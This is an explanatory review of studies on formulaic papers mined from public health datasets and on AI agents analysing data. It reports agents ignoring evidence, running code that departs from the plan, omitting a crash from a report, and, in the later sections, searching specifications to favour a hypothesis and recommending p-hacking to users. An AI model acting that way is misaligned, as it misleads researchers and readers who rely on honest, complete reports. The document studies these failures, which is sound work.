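The best-documented case of selective data use involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Its organizers aim to recruit about 10,000 people in the United States every two years, and the latest release has over 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software packages automate the download.

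In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that linked a single predictor to a single health condition. They searched PubMed and Scopus for titles that contained "NHANES", a form of "correlation" or "association", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results and a third settled disagreements. They kept original studies published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024 that proposed a statistically significant association, and excluded studies that examined several factors together. This left 341 papers in 147 journals.

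Journals published about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The primary author had a Chinese affiliation on 2 of the 25 papers published up to 2020 and on 292 of the 316 published after that.

Suchak and colleagues checked whether the 14 papers on one blood marker, the systemic immune-inflammation index, each used all the years of data available at the time. They report that four papers used every available year and ten used only some, but their table shows only three that used every year. Of the two papers on diabetes, one covers 2003 to 2018 and the other 2017 to 2020, while the diabetes data run from 1999 to 2020.

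A paper may cover only a few years because no other data exist. The paper on atopic dermatitis used only 2001 to 2006, but NHANES had no other years for that condition. The median paper among the 341 used just four years of data, which is therefore weak evidence that available data were left out. Some of the omissions are also small. The papers on overactive bladder and kidney stones left out only the 2019–2020 round of the survey, which the pandemic had interrupted. The liver paper is harder to explain, since it used 2017 to 2020 when most of its measures went back to 1999.

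Suchak and colleagues counted a paper as selective if it used part of a series "without any justification", so by their definition none of the ten selective papers gave a reason. They did not count how many of the 341 papers justified their choice of years or how many were restricted to one sex or age group, though they remark that many discussed such subsets. They also did not rerun any paper's analysis with the missing years restored, so it is unknown whether the omissions changed any results.

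### What a correction did to the depression findings

The 341 papers had a different problem with variables. Each presented one predictor in isolation, even for conditions with many known causes, although most adjusted for factors such as age, sex and smoking. Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers. Vitamin D was the predictor in one and physical activity in two others, so the invented example above is plausible.

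Testing predictors one paper at a time also hides how many tests researchers have run. A team that tested 28 predictors together would normally apply a false discovery correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it calls significant. Suchak and colleagues applied one, the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, to the 28 papers as if a single team had written them. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the p-value ranked k becomes

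p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k.

For 28 tests, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. Inflammatory bowel disease ranked thirteenth, with p = 0.002, so its corrected p-value is 0.002 × 28 × 3.93 / 13, or 0.017, which is still significant. The p-value for muscle mass rises from 0.008 to 0.059, which is no longer significant. After correction, 13 of the 28 associations remained significant and 15 did not, including those for vitamin D, the Mediterranean diet and one of the two papers on physical activity.

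That result depends heavily on the method. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which leaves out the sum in brackets, would have kept all 28 associations, because the search admitted only significant findings and even the largest p-value, 0.044, was below 0.05. But 28 is only the number of published associations, and nobody knows how many predictors researchers tried. The stricter method with 28 tests gives the same answer as the milder one with about 110, and researchers could plausibly have run that many on a survey with 700 variables. "Thirteen of 28" therefore illustrates the danger reasonably well, but it is a poor estimate of how many of the findings are false.

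### What the study cannot show about AI

Suchak and colleagues inferred the use of AI from the timing of the surge and the template-like form of the papers, without observing anyone using it. They say they are not attributing individual papers to paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts for sale. The timing only partly fits, because the number of papers tripled in 2022, from 11 to 33, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Much of the early rise could have come from people writing the text themselves and using software that downloads NHANES data automatically. Generative AI more plausibly contributed to the growth in 2023 and 2024, but the study can't separate its effect from those of other causes.

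Three of these researchers later joined others to look for similar surges elsewhere. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health datasets, forecast the number for each dataset from its 2014–2022 trend, and compared the forecast with the actual number. For nine datasets, the number of papers rose above the forecast range and their titles became more formulaic. Papers mentioning these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, which was 11,577 more than forecast. The steepest rise, more than seventeenfold, was in papers mentioning CDC WONDER, a US government source of mortality and other health statistics. The word "trends" appeared in 20 per cent of those papers' titles in 2022 and 69 per cent in 2025.

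These figures make it unlikely that NHANES is a special case, but they come from counting papers and title words. Spick and colleagues did not check which years or variables the papers used. They acknowledge that some of the growth may have legitimate causes, such as new data releases at UK Biobank. They also acknowledge that they can't tell from outside whether papers came from paper mills or from individuals working separately with language models.

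### How journals and data owners responded

Frontiers, which had published 22 per cent of the 341 papers, now requires authors who run simple queries on public data to add new experimental validation or data from their own institution. The publisher's account of the policy, *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), reports that Frontiers rejected 1,382 NHANES submissions between May and September 2025. *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) says that PLOS journals automatically reject such manuscripts unless the authors provide further work that validates the results. Its advice to authors includes preregistering the protocol and covering all relevant exposures or outcomes.

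Validating a result in a second dataset protects well against a lucky choice of years, because a lucky result probably won't recur, but it protects much less against an omitted variable. If active people have more vitamin D and less depression in both datasets, the misleading association will appear in both. Cunha and colleagues partly address this by suggesting populations where the confounding factors differ.

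The *Journal of Global Health* asks authors to explain five aspects of any analysis of open data. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* argues that this is unlikely to work, since generative AI can write the explanations too. It favours requiring researchers to apply for access, as data owners such as UK Biobank do. Suchak and colleagues also want data owners to issue application numbers that publications must cite, and Spick and colleagues want controlled access and compulsory preregistration.

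Access controls alone don't seem to be enough. Among the nine datasets with surges, the Chinese ageing study CHARLS requires an application, the intensive-care database MIMIC requires credentials and the patient-record network TriNetX requires an institutional licence. The number of papers using them still grew by factors of 2.9, 2.3 and 8, respectively, between 2022 and 2025. An application probably helps only if it commits researchers to a question and a span of data, and someone later checks the paper against both.

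### How much of a database an agent examines

In controlled tests of agents, researchers don't have to guess who used AI. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, gave agents a database and a subject, such as one hospital patient, but no question. The agents decided when to stop querying the data. The three databases held hospital records, readings from wearable devices and company accounts. The researchers scored the agents' findings against 2,058 facts drawn from material the agents couldn't see, such as doctors' notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, recovering about 48 per cent of the facts on average, while GPT-5.2 recovered 37 per cent.

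When the researchers examined 206 of the missed facts by hand, they attributed 58 per cent to insufficient exploration. In some cases the agent never opened the relevant tables or fields, mainly because it stopped too early. In others it found the right data but did not look closely enough. (Liu and colleagues also scored coverage, as the share of available fields an agent accessed.)

Stating the question helps. When Liu and colleagues turned the facts into explicit questions for one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, its average score rose from 33 to 43 per cent, although it fell slightly on the wearable-device data. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 104 specific questions, each with one correct answer. GPT-5.5 did best, with 57 per cent correct. Choosing the wrong data caused 11 per cent of the wrong answers, or 13 per cent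 according to a second AI judge. Faulty plans and code caused nearly all the rest.

So agents are fairly good at finding the data when the question points to them. "Did the programme work?" is less specific about which data to use than any of those 104 questions, so an agent answering it could more easily stop before finding all the relevant data. Finding the right file can also be difficult when there are very many files. *SANA* (2026) found that replacing keyword search with an ideal search improved the results of two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 mini, by 14.1 and 13.3 per cent.

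Faulty code can also remove records without anyone choosing to exclude them. In the 104-question test, agents had to extract dates from patent records, which wrote them in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The agents wrote text-matching patterns that missed some of these forms, and they answered none of the patent questions correctly. The researchers class this as an implementation error, but a record may also drop out of the analysis if the code can't read its date. *OGDA* (2026) lists skipped rows and mishandled missing values among data agents' cleaning errors. A boundary error in a date filter can also remove a whole cohort.

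### Evidence that agents collected and then ignored

*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* (Science News, 2026) reported that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of scientific reasoning tasks. The figure comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), in which Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying a molecule, working out a hidden electrical circuit and simulating a material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in just over 600 of the runs with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and judgement, and marked the links between steps. Evidence counted as ignored if no later step used it.

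In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It called a tool that returned 20 candidate structures, including the correct one, but then ignored the list and guessed structures one by one. In another run, an agent noticed that its proposed structure would produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three, but submitted the structure anyway.

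In 53 per cent of all labelled runs, the agent left at least one hypothesis untested, and in 26 per cent it revised a belief after contrary evidence. The models differed considerably. The table gives the percentage of runs with each pattern, averaged across tasks.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected evidence and never used it | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 48 | 44 | 72 |
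| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41 | 21 | 13 |

The headline figures make the problem look worse than it is. A run counts towards the 68 per cent if the agent ignored evidence even once. Claude, which performed best on the tasks, also tended to make the most tool calls, so it had more evidence to ignore. Agents left evidence unused most often on the routine procedural tasks, in 82 per cent of runs, but the best agents had near-perfect scores on those tasks when given enough guidance, so much of that evidence presumably didn't matter. The 26 per cent is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea, although Science News describes it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence. The unresolved contradictions are more worrying, because in those runs the evidence clearly mattered.

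The labelling is another source of doubt. Three experts reviewed 25 runs and agreed with 95.7 per cent of Claude's labels. But they appear to have judged only the labels and links Claude supplied, so they would not have found links it missed. Each missed link makes a piece of evidence look ignored.

All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and none of the tasks was a statistical analysis of survey or trial data. The study shows that agents can produce decisive evidence and then ignore it. It did not measure how often current agents do this with a researcher's dataset, so the 68 per cent is not an estimate of that rate.

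Requiring an agent to record its beliefs may make neglected results easier to spot. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, but never stated a belief and updated it. A protocol that tied every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence produced a record that could be traced from each hypothesis to its verdict. Even with such a record, the agent can still give a result too little weight.

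### What a reader can notice

Missing years are the easiest omission to notice from a paper alone, provided that the paper states its dates and the dataset has public documentation, which was all Suchak and colleagues needed. A reader of the tutoring report would also need the plan or the data file to learn that six years of data were available. Readers can detect rows lost to faulty code only if the report gives the number of records before and after each step.

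A reader needs more knowledge to notice an unused variable. Even if the paper lists its covariates and the dataset's documentation lists the other variables, the reader won't find it odd that physical activity was left out unless they know it matters to depression.

A reader is very unlikely to notice evidence that the agent produced and ignored. The report on the molecule could present a structure and some supporting spectra without revealing that the agent had ignored a list containing the right answer. Only the execution log shows this. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, also point to analyses that could have disproved a claim but that nobody ran. Even the full log doesn't record these, so readers have to work out for themselves which test is missing.

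## Running something other than the written plan

Suppose the tutoring plan covers every pupil with a maths score, including those who scored zero. The agent restates this correctly in its report, but its code keeps only the rows where the score is greater than zero, because the agent typed ">" instead of "≥". The code runs and prints a plausible estimate that leaves out every pupil who scored zero, even though the plan is sound and the data file is complete.

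Code that departs from the written plan can still run without an error. Sara Altman and Simon Couch of Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, pointed out in a 2026 conference abstract that an agent writing software can often test whether its code achieves the goal, but that it is less clear whether an analysis has given a correct result. Of the wrong answers in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, 31 per cent came from a faulty plan, and 57 per cent came from faulty code when the plan was sound and the data were right. In one case, code meant to extract a book's publication year extracted part of its ISBN instead.

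### An eye study with a published answer

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent data that Fu and others had already analysed and published. The data cover 7,802 eyes and 118,255 visits to Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The patients were receiving drug injections for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision.

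The published study measured how long an eye took to reach at least 70 letters on a standard chart, how long it stayed there, and how long it took to fall to 35 letters or fewer. It estimated median times with the Kaplan–Meier method and used Cox models to relate the timing to factors such as age and initial vision.

Every run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and took place between February and July 2026 in one of three modes. In Chat, the model writes code but can't run scripts by itself. In Code, it writes scripts and runs them on the user's computer. Cowork gives it the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. The agents also received one of three levels of instruction: some got only the data and had to propose research questions, some got the three outcome definitions and had to write and carry out a plan, and some got a complete plan based on the published methods. Each combination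 of mode and instruction level was repeated three times, for a total of 27 runs. Of these, 18 involved an analysis, including one that produced nothing.

### Where the code departed

The main figure for comparison is a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups reach an outcome at any given time, among those who have not yet reached it. The published value of 1.434 means that the rate of reaching 70 letters was 43 per cent higher for every five extra letters an eye could read at the start.

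| Agent started from | Run | Eyes analysed | Hazard ratio per five letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| General aim | Chat 1 | 5,794 | None (code crashed) |
| General aim | Chat 2 and 3, Code 1 to 3 | 5,794 | About 1.44 (reported as 1.075 per letter) |
| General aim | Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 |
| General aim | Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 |
| General aim | Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 |
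| Supplied plan | Chat 1 | 5,978 | 1.260 |
| Supplied plan | Chat 2 | 5,978 | 1.219 |
| Supplied plan | Chat 3 | 5,978 | About 1.430 |
| Supplied plan | Code 1 | 5,978 | 1.264 |
| Supplied plan | Code 2 | 5,978 | 1.436 |
| Supplied plan | Code 3 | 5,978 | About 1.430 |
| Supplied plan | Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.433 |
| Supplied plan | Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 |
| Supplied plan | Cowork 3 | No output | No output |

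All six Chat and Code runs that started from the general aim lost 184 eyes. Wu and colleagues traced the loss to a strict inequality, the same kind of slip as in the tutoring example. Their text mentions only those six runs, but their results table gives the same count of 5,794 eyes for a Cowork run, bringing the total to seven of nine. The loss had little visible effect on the estimates, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect it. The median time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, and the hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter is equivalent to 1.44 (1.075⁵) per five letters.

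It is debatable whether this was a departure from the agents' own plans, because a plan that leaves the boundary open lets the code settle it. The supplied plan made the eligibility criteria explicit, and seven of the eight completed runs that used it had the right 5,978 eyes. (The text claims all eight, but the table gives 5,809 for one.)

Including injection count was a plainer departure from the plan, which excluded it from the Cox model and explained why. The usual objection to including such a total is that it grows with time, so an eye that takes longer to improve will have had more injections. According to the text, every run that divided follow-up into intervals, as the plan described, included injection count anyway. Four of the hazard ratios fell to between 1.219 and 1.264. At 1.219, the association with initial vision is about half its published size.

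The results table makes it hard to tell how many runs added injection count, although the plan required leaving it out. All eight completed runs have the same triangle for that variable, which a footnote defines as partial success with a "required variable". Two earlier runs that left the variable out are marked wrong, and so is the published analysis. Four of the eight hazard ratios are almost identical to the published one, which would be surprising if those runs had added the variable in the same way as the other four. The published study must have included injection number in one of its models, however, because Fu and colleagues (2020) report a hazard ratio of 1.123 for it in *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy*.

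The hazard ratios are probably a better guide than the symbols. Judging by them, four of the eight runs seem to have departed from the written plan in a way that mattered, though one of the four had other faults that could explain its hazard ratio. The clearest case is Cowork 2 in the general-aim group. Its plan excluded injection count, but its code included it, and the hazard ratio was 1.329.

The supplied-plan run with 5,809 eyes went wrong in several ways. The agent used Python instead of R, the language of the published analysis. To let variables change over time, analysts divide each eye's follow-up into intervals and give each interval a row. The published analysis had 35,949 rows and this run had 83,088. The model's concordance was 0.867, up from 0.749 in the published analysis. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs in which a model correctly predicts which eye will reach the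 outcome first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dividing the same follow-up into smaller intervals adds no information about the eyes, but a reader who saw only the output would think the model was unusually good. The agent also reversed the effect of initial vision. It reported that better initial vision was "paradoxically associated" with a shorter spell of good vision and offered an explanation, but the cause was a fault in the code.

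In Chat 1 of the general-aim group, the plan treated vision as a continuous measure in steps of five letters, but the code sorted it into categories and crashed. The report gave results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. Five other runs reported the effect per letter, which is mathematically equivalent but unusual in eye research. Someone comparing 1.075 per letter with 1.434 per five letters could easily think the effect had nearly vanished. Cowork 3 in the same group reported an accurate hazard ratio for vision, but claimed that the drug aflibercept helped eyes reach 70 letters faster, which the published study had not found.

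The reports nearly always gave the numbers in the execution logs accurately, so checking the reports against the logs would have caught few of these errors. The departures from the plan affected the conclusions. Of the eight completed runs with the supplied plan, four had hazard ratios near 1.434, and only those four produced reports that a clinician rated satisfactory on every criterion. Among the other four, one report found no significant link between age and reaching 70 letters, and another found no drug effect on any outcome, both of which contradict the published study.

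Claude could have noticed some of this. When Wu and colleagues asked it about the study without giving it any files, it recalled the published cohort size and hazard ratio, possibly with help from a web search. In its analyses, it reported the 5,794 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.329 that its code had produced. That was honest and much better than pasting in remembered results, but Claude apparently didn't check its output against what it could recall.

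### Detailed plans and accurate code

Reviewers found that all nine plans the agents wrote for themselves listed the right methods. Chat 1 and Cowork 2 wrote the two best plans, but Chat 1's code crashed and Cowork 2's code added the excluded variable. Cowork 1 wrote the least specific plan, but its analysis had the right number of eyes, with a hazard ratio of 1.427.

Nine plans are too few to show that plan quality and code quality are unrelated. A detailed plan also gives the code more chances to deviate. If a plan never mentions injection count, for example, the code can't contradict it on that point. But a researcher clearly can't learn what the code does by reading the plan, even an excellent one.

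Supplying a complete plan largely corrected the number of eyes, but only four of the eight resulting hazard ratios were close to the published one, compared with seven of eight when the agents started from the general aim. The groups are small, so the difference could be due to chance. The plan may also have caused the problem by describing the interval structure, which analysts often use for variables that build up over time, such as the number of injections.

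A more detailed specification does help in ordinary programming if it adds the right detail. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared AI-assisted solutions written from specifications of varying completeness. Specifications that spelled out all the constraints roughly halved failures on hidden tests (ratio 0.48, 95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.93). A partial version, which required only constraints and assumptions, made no clear difference.

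### Instructions to leave something out

Wu and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce what a plan describes more reliably than what it deliberately omits. This is plausible because nothing in a model formula marks a variable as deliberately excluded. Treatment variables are also common in statistical models in medicine, so an agent may add one by default.

Studies of code generation have also found models departing from instructions. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models obeyed over 99 per cent of constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. Models also seemed to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". A model may understand an instruction and still break it. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code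 Generation* (2026) describes a model that confirmed a user's prohibitions point by point, then regenerated import statements the user had told it to leave out.

If this is the mechanism, a plan should list every variable in the model or write out the formula, as well as name what to exclude. Nobody has tested whether this would have kept injection count out, but it would at least let a reviewer check the model by comparing two lists of variables. Wu and colleagues advise reviewers to check the formula in the code rather than rely on the plan.

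### A published analysis with faults of its own

A Cox model with a single hazard ratio assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. When Wu and colleagues tested the published model, several important variables violated this assumption, including initial vision, whose published hazard ratio was 1.434. That figure is therefore a kind of average of a ratio that changes over time, and the runs that came closest to it have the same weakness. The original code also did not account for multiple records from the same patient, which can make margins of error too narrow.

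None of the agents tested the assumption in the original runs, and only one mentioned it. When the researchers later asked for checks, agents carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. The paper describes these in one place as checks for overlapping variables and in another as tests of the constant-ratio assumption.

A result close to 1.434 is good evidence that an agent followed the supplied plan, but not that its statistics were sound. The most useful agent would have run the planned model, tested the assumption and reported that it did not hold.

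### Reimplementing 48 published papers

The eye study used one dataset, which researchers had already cleaned, and one model. Three repeats per combination are enough to show that an error happens but too few to show how often. The study's three modes also had different tools available, so the comparison is weak. Newer models may well do better.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, ran a broader test with 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced. A language model extracted a description of each paper's methods, without the results. Agents then had to write the code from scratch, using this description, the data and blank versions of the results tables. The researchers checked the runs for agents that had looked up the original code or results.

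The best system was GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model use files and run code. Of the coefficients it produced, 91 per cent had the same sign as the original, and over 80 per cent were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original estimate. The same model running in another program, mini-SWE-agent, got only 75 per cent of the signs right, compared with the 68 per cent it would have got by always guessing "positive". The better system also used far more computation, which may partly explain its results.

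Many of the discrepancies were not departures from instructions. For example, one paper did not disclose how its data coded political parties, so the agents had to guess. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, assumed that code 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed that 200 did.

Two other agents did ignore the descriptions they were given, but their tables would have looked complete to a reader. One description called for a mediation analysis with covariates and one-sided p-values. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Claude Code instead calculated a simple difference between effects and reported two-sided p-values. In its version of the same table, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex swapped two sets of experimental conditions, so each column contained results for the other condition.

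Kohler and colleagues found that gaps in the papers caused more discrepancies than agent errors did, but the proportions are uncertain. GPT-5.4 attributed 33 per cent of the 334 discrepancies to agent errors, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45 per cent of the same set to them. Human reviewers confirmed that 49 of 53 flagged discrepancies were real, but agreed with only 33 of the 49 stated causes.

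Agents have less to interpret when they receive the original code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the original materials for 221 tasks, and both reproduced a large share of the findings. Reproducing findings this way is useful for checking published work, but a researcher with a new question has no original code to give the agent.

### The same mistake in every run

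Rerunning the agent and comparing the answers may not reveal a coding error. In the eye study, it would have missed the loss of 184 eyes, because all three Chat runs and all three Code runs from the general aim lost that same number. Two of the Code runs were identical throughout. No session had access to another, but the same model wrote the code each time, with the same tendencies.

In the eye study, the completed runs all put the median time an eye stayed at 70 letters or better at 0.54 years. Wu and colleagues take the consistency of the median times as a sign that this step may be dependable, but the abstract of the published study gives 1.1 years. The two figures may rest on different definitions of how long good vision lasted, so both could be right. The agreement among the runs doesn't show which definition the researcher wanted.

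*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of repetition in small models answering rough numerical estimation questions. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. At that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to about 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.1, independent ones. When the two answers came from different models, the correlation was 0.591. Writing analysis code is a different task, so the correlations may differ.

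Agents don't always analyse data the same way when given the same task again. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) ran each of its set-ups ten times on one analysis and found distinct clusters of estimates, caused by different choices about missing values, sorting and which records to include. Kohler and colleagues reran 20 papers with Claude Code and Codex, and between 25 and 32 per cent of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. In those cases a second run would have revealed a problem to the researcher, but not which version followed the plan.

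## Running many analyses and reporting one

When two runs of the same plan disagree, the researcher could report either result. Human analysts have always been able to try several analyses and keep the best, but each attempt took time. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 statistical models and choose one to report. This took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 per agent.

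### The chance of a false positive

Eight independent tests of a tutoring programme with no effect have about a 22 per cent chance of producing a p-value of 0.03 or lower. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

If the researcher would welcome only a positive effect, the figure is about 18 per cent, because half of false positives show a negative effect.

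Tests of eight specifications usually aren't independent, as tests on eight separate groups of pupils would be, because they use much the same pupils, with an extra covariate in some and a few exclusions in others. If the pupils who got offers happened to be slightly better at maths, that chance difference will affect most of the eight estimates, so they tend to reach significance together or not at all. The table gives the percentage chance of at least one false positive in two-sided tests, assuming normally distributed test statistics that are all equally correlated.

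| Correlation between test statistics | Eight specifications | 100 specifications |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 34 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 22 |
| 1 (identical) | 5 | 5 |

Searching through very similar models raises the error rate less than the simple formula implies, but trying a hundred of them can still more than quadruple it. How correlated the results are depends on what the agent varies. Adding one covariate often changes little, while switching to another outcome or a small subgroup can give a nearly independent test.

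### Patterns in random numbers

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski gave Claude Code a file of random numbers, labelled as five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour for 100 people, and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code compared the variables pair by pair and reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When Kucharski said that it had compared a lot of things, it counted about 25 tests, multiplied the p-value by 25 to get 0.475, and retracted the finding. In 25 independent tests of random data, at least one p-value is 0.019 or lower about 38 per cent of the time.

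Kucharski had asked for a search, so the agent was following the request when it ran one. In its first answer, the agent mentioned that it had covered all the pairs, but it did not adjust for the number of tests. It could do so as soon as someone asked.

A new session on the same file reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001) and offered explanations. That result would still be significant after the same correction, since multiplying its p-value by 25 gives 0.0025. But the first session had reported that the strongest result in the file had a p-value of 0.019. At least one session probably made a mistake or ran a different kind of test, so correcting for the number of tests would not have fixed every problem.

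*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes a test of four agents on simulated forecasting problems. Each agent could submit a model and report whether it expected the model to beat a simple historical average. When there was nothing to predict, all four reported success more often than a conventional test did. Adding one sentence that set a 5 per cent significance level reduced the false positives of the three commercial agents, but also made them miss more of the real effects.

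### Asking for a particular answer

Bertran and colleagues studied what happens when the researcher hopes for a particular result, which nobody did in those tests. They varied the prompt in their fixed-estimand experiment, which used four models from 2025 and three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a US election survey that the agents used to study television news and political views.

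The prompt had five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one told the agent to assume it was already convinced of the hypothesis and said the researcher needed the analysis for a manuscript. The other two instructed the agent to search exhaustively and present the most favourable specification it could defend. The stronger of these made maximum support for the hypothesis the primary goal and told the agent not to mention that goal in its report.

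The 4,946 runs reached very different conclusions. On the election survey, estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on the number of covariates, the regression method, and how the agent calculated standard errors and combined election years. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 for the programming trial. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, including more than half of the confirmation-seeking ones, which reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

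Calling the hypothesis plausible had little effect. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between results under the sceptical and convinced prompts, and in two of the three datasets the p-values under both were similar to those under the neutral prompt. So a researcher who expresses some optimism probably does little harm in a set-up like this, but one who asks for a favourable specification is much more likely to get one.

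Miao and colleagues found a larger effect of belief alone. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 one of two opposing beliefs about a question, told them all to analyse the data rigorously, and asked for no particular result. One question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, using the survey that Breznau and colleagues had given to human teams. The agents estimated how much support changes when the share of immigrants rises by one point. Estimates from agents with pro-immigration and anti-immigration beliefs differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 between human teams with opposing views. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes, the gap between agents was still 0.8 points.

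The number of models the agents ran probably explains much of the contrast with Bertran and colleagues' results. Miao and colleagues' agents worked in ten rounds of ten models and saw the earlier results before each new round. The pro- and anti-immigration agents got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap then widened with each round, and again when each agent chose which model to report. In one case, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either reaction is reasonable, but a belief that slightly influences each choice can have a large effect over ten rounds. Fixing the estimand in advance did not remove the gap. The reports also showed little sign of the beliefs' influence, since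 an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of them.

Two analyses can reach opposite conclusions while disagreeing less than those conclusions suggest. In April 2026, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same NHANES health data and opposite goals. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible choices. The first estimated that a depression score falls by 0.045 points for each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points on the same scale (p = 0.855), with a 95 per cent interval from −0.050 to 0.060, which contains the first agent's estimate. The second agent had mostly produced a less precise analysis, and a researcher who wants to find "no relationship" can easily do so this way.

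Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect (*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, described in Balani and Panda 2026, *Reporting Under Pressure*). They used eight prompts, which combined two framings of the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result. The estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for a significant result, calling them scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents systematically tried different specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the research design left more choices open.

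Asking how much an estimate varies across specifications is legitimate, which is probably why the agents complied. The harm comes from reporting the most favourable estimate as the answer. Similar framing may explain why the agents in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues searched so readily, since the confirmation-seeking prompts presented the work as a stress test of how far the data could support the hypothesis.

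The freedom to run more analyses seems to matter more here than any willingness to misdescribe results. In Balani and Panda's own test, the model received a fixed summary of results and could not analyse anything further. A quarter of the 480 prompts asked for the most persuasive favourable interpretation, yet only 5 of the 480 responses presented a result as more positive than it was. (Some responses misread the results in other ways.)

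Real users make such requests too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use for A/B tests, which randomly assign a product's users to different versions of it. Some staff asked the agent whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. A four-week experiment contains 22 such periods, and the agent can check each one in seconds. One staff member had found that dropping a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to drop it. In some sessions, the agent also recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing days with unfavourable readings.

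Daley and colleagues show that this problem occurs at work, but they don't report how many sessions went this way. The users made these requests after seeing results. An agent that finds the favourable week has done what the user asked, but it hasn't answered the stated question, which was whether the new version works over the planned length of the experiment.

### When a model labels the data

Researchers also use language models to produce data, for instance to label thousands of speeches as about the economy or not. The researcher chooses the model and the prompt before the statistical analysis begins, and those choices can change the conclusion.

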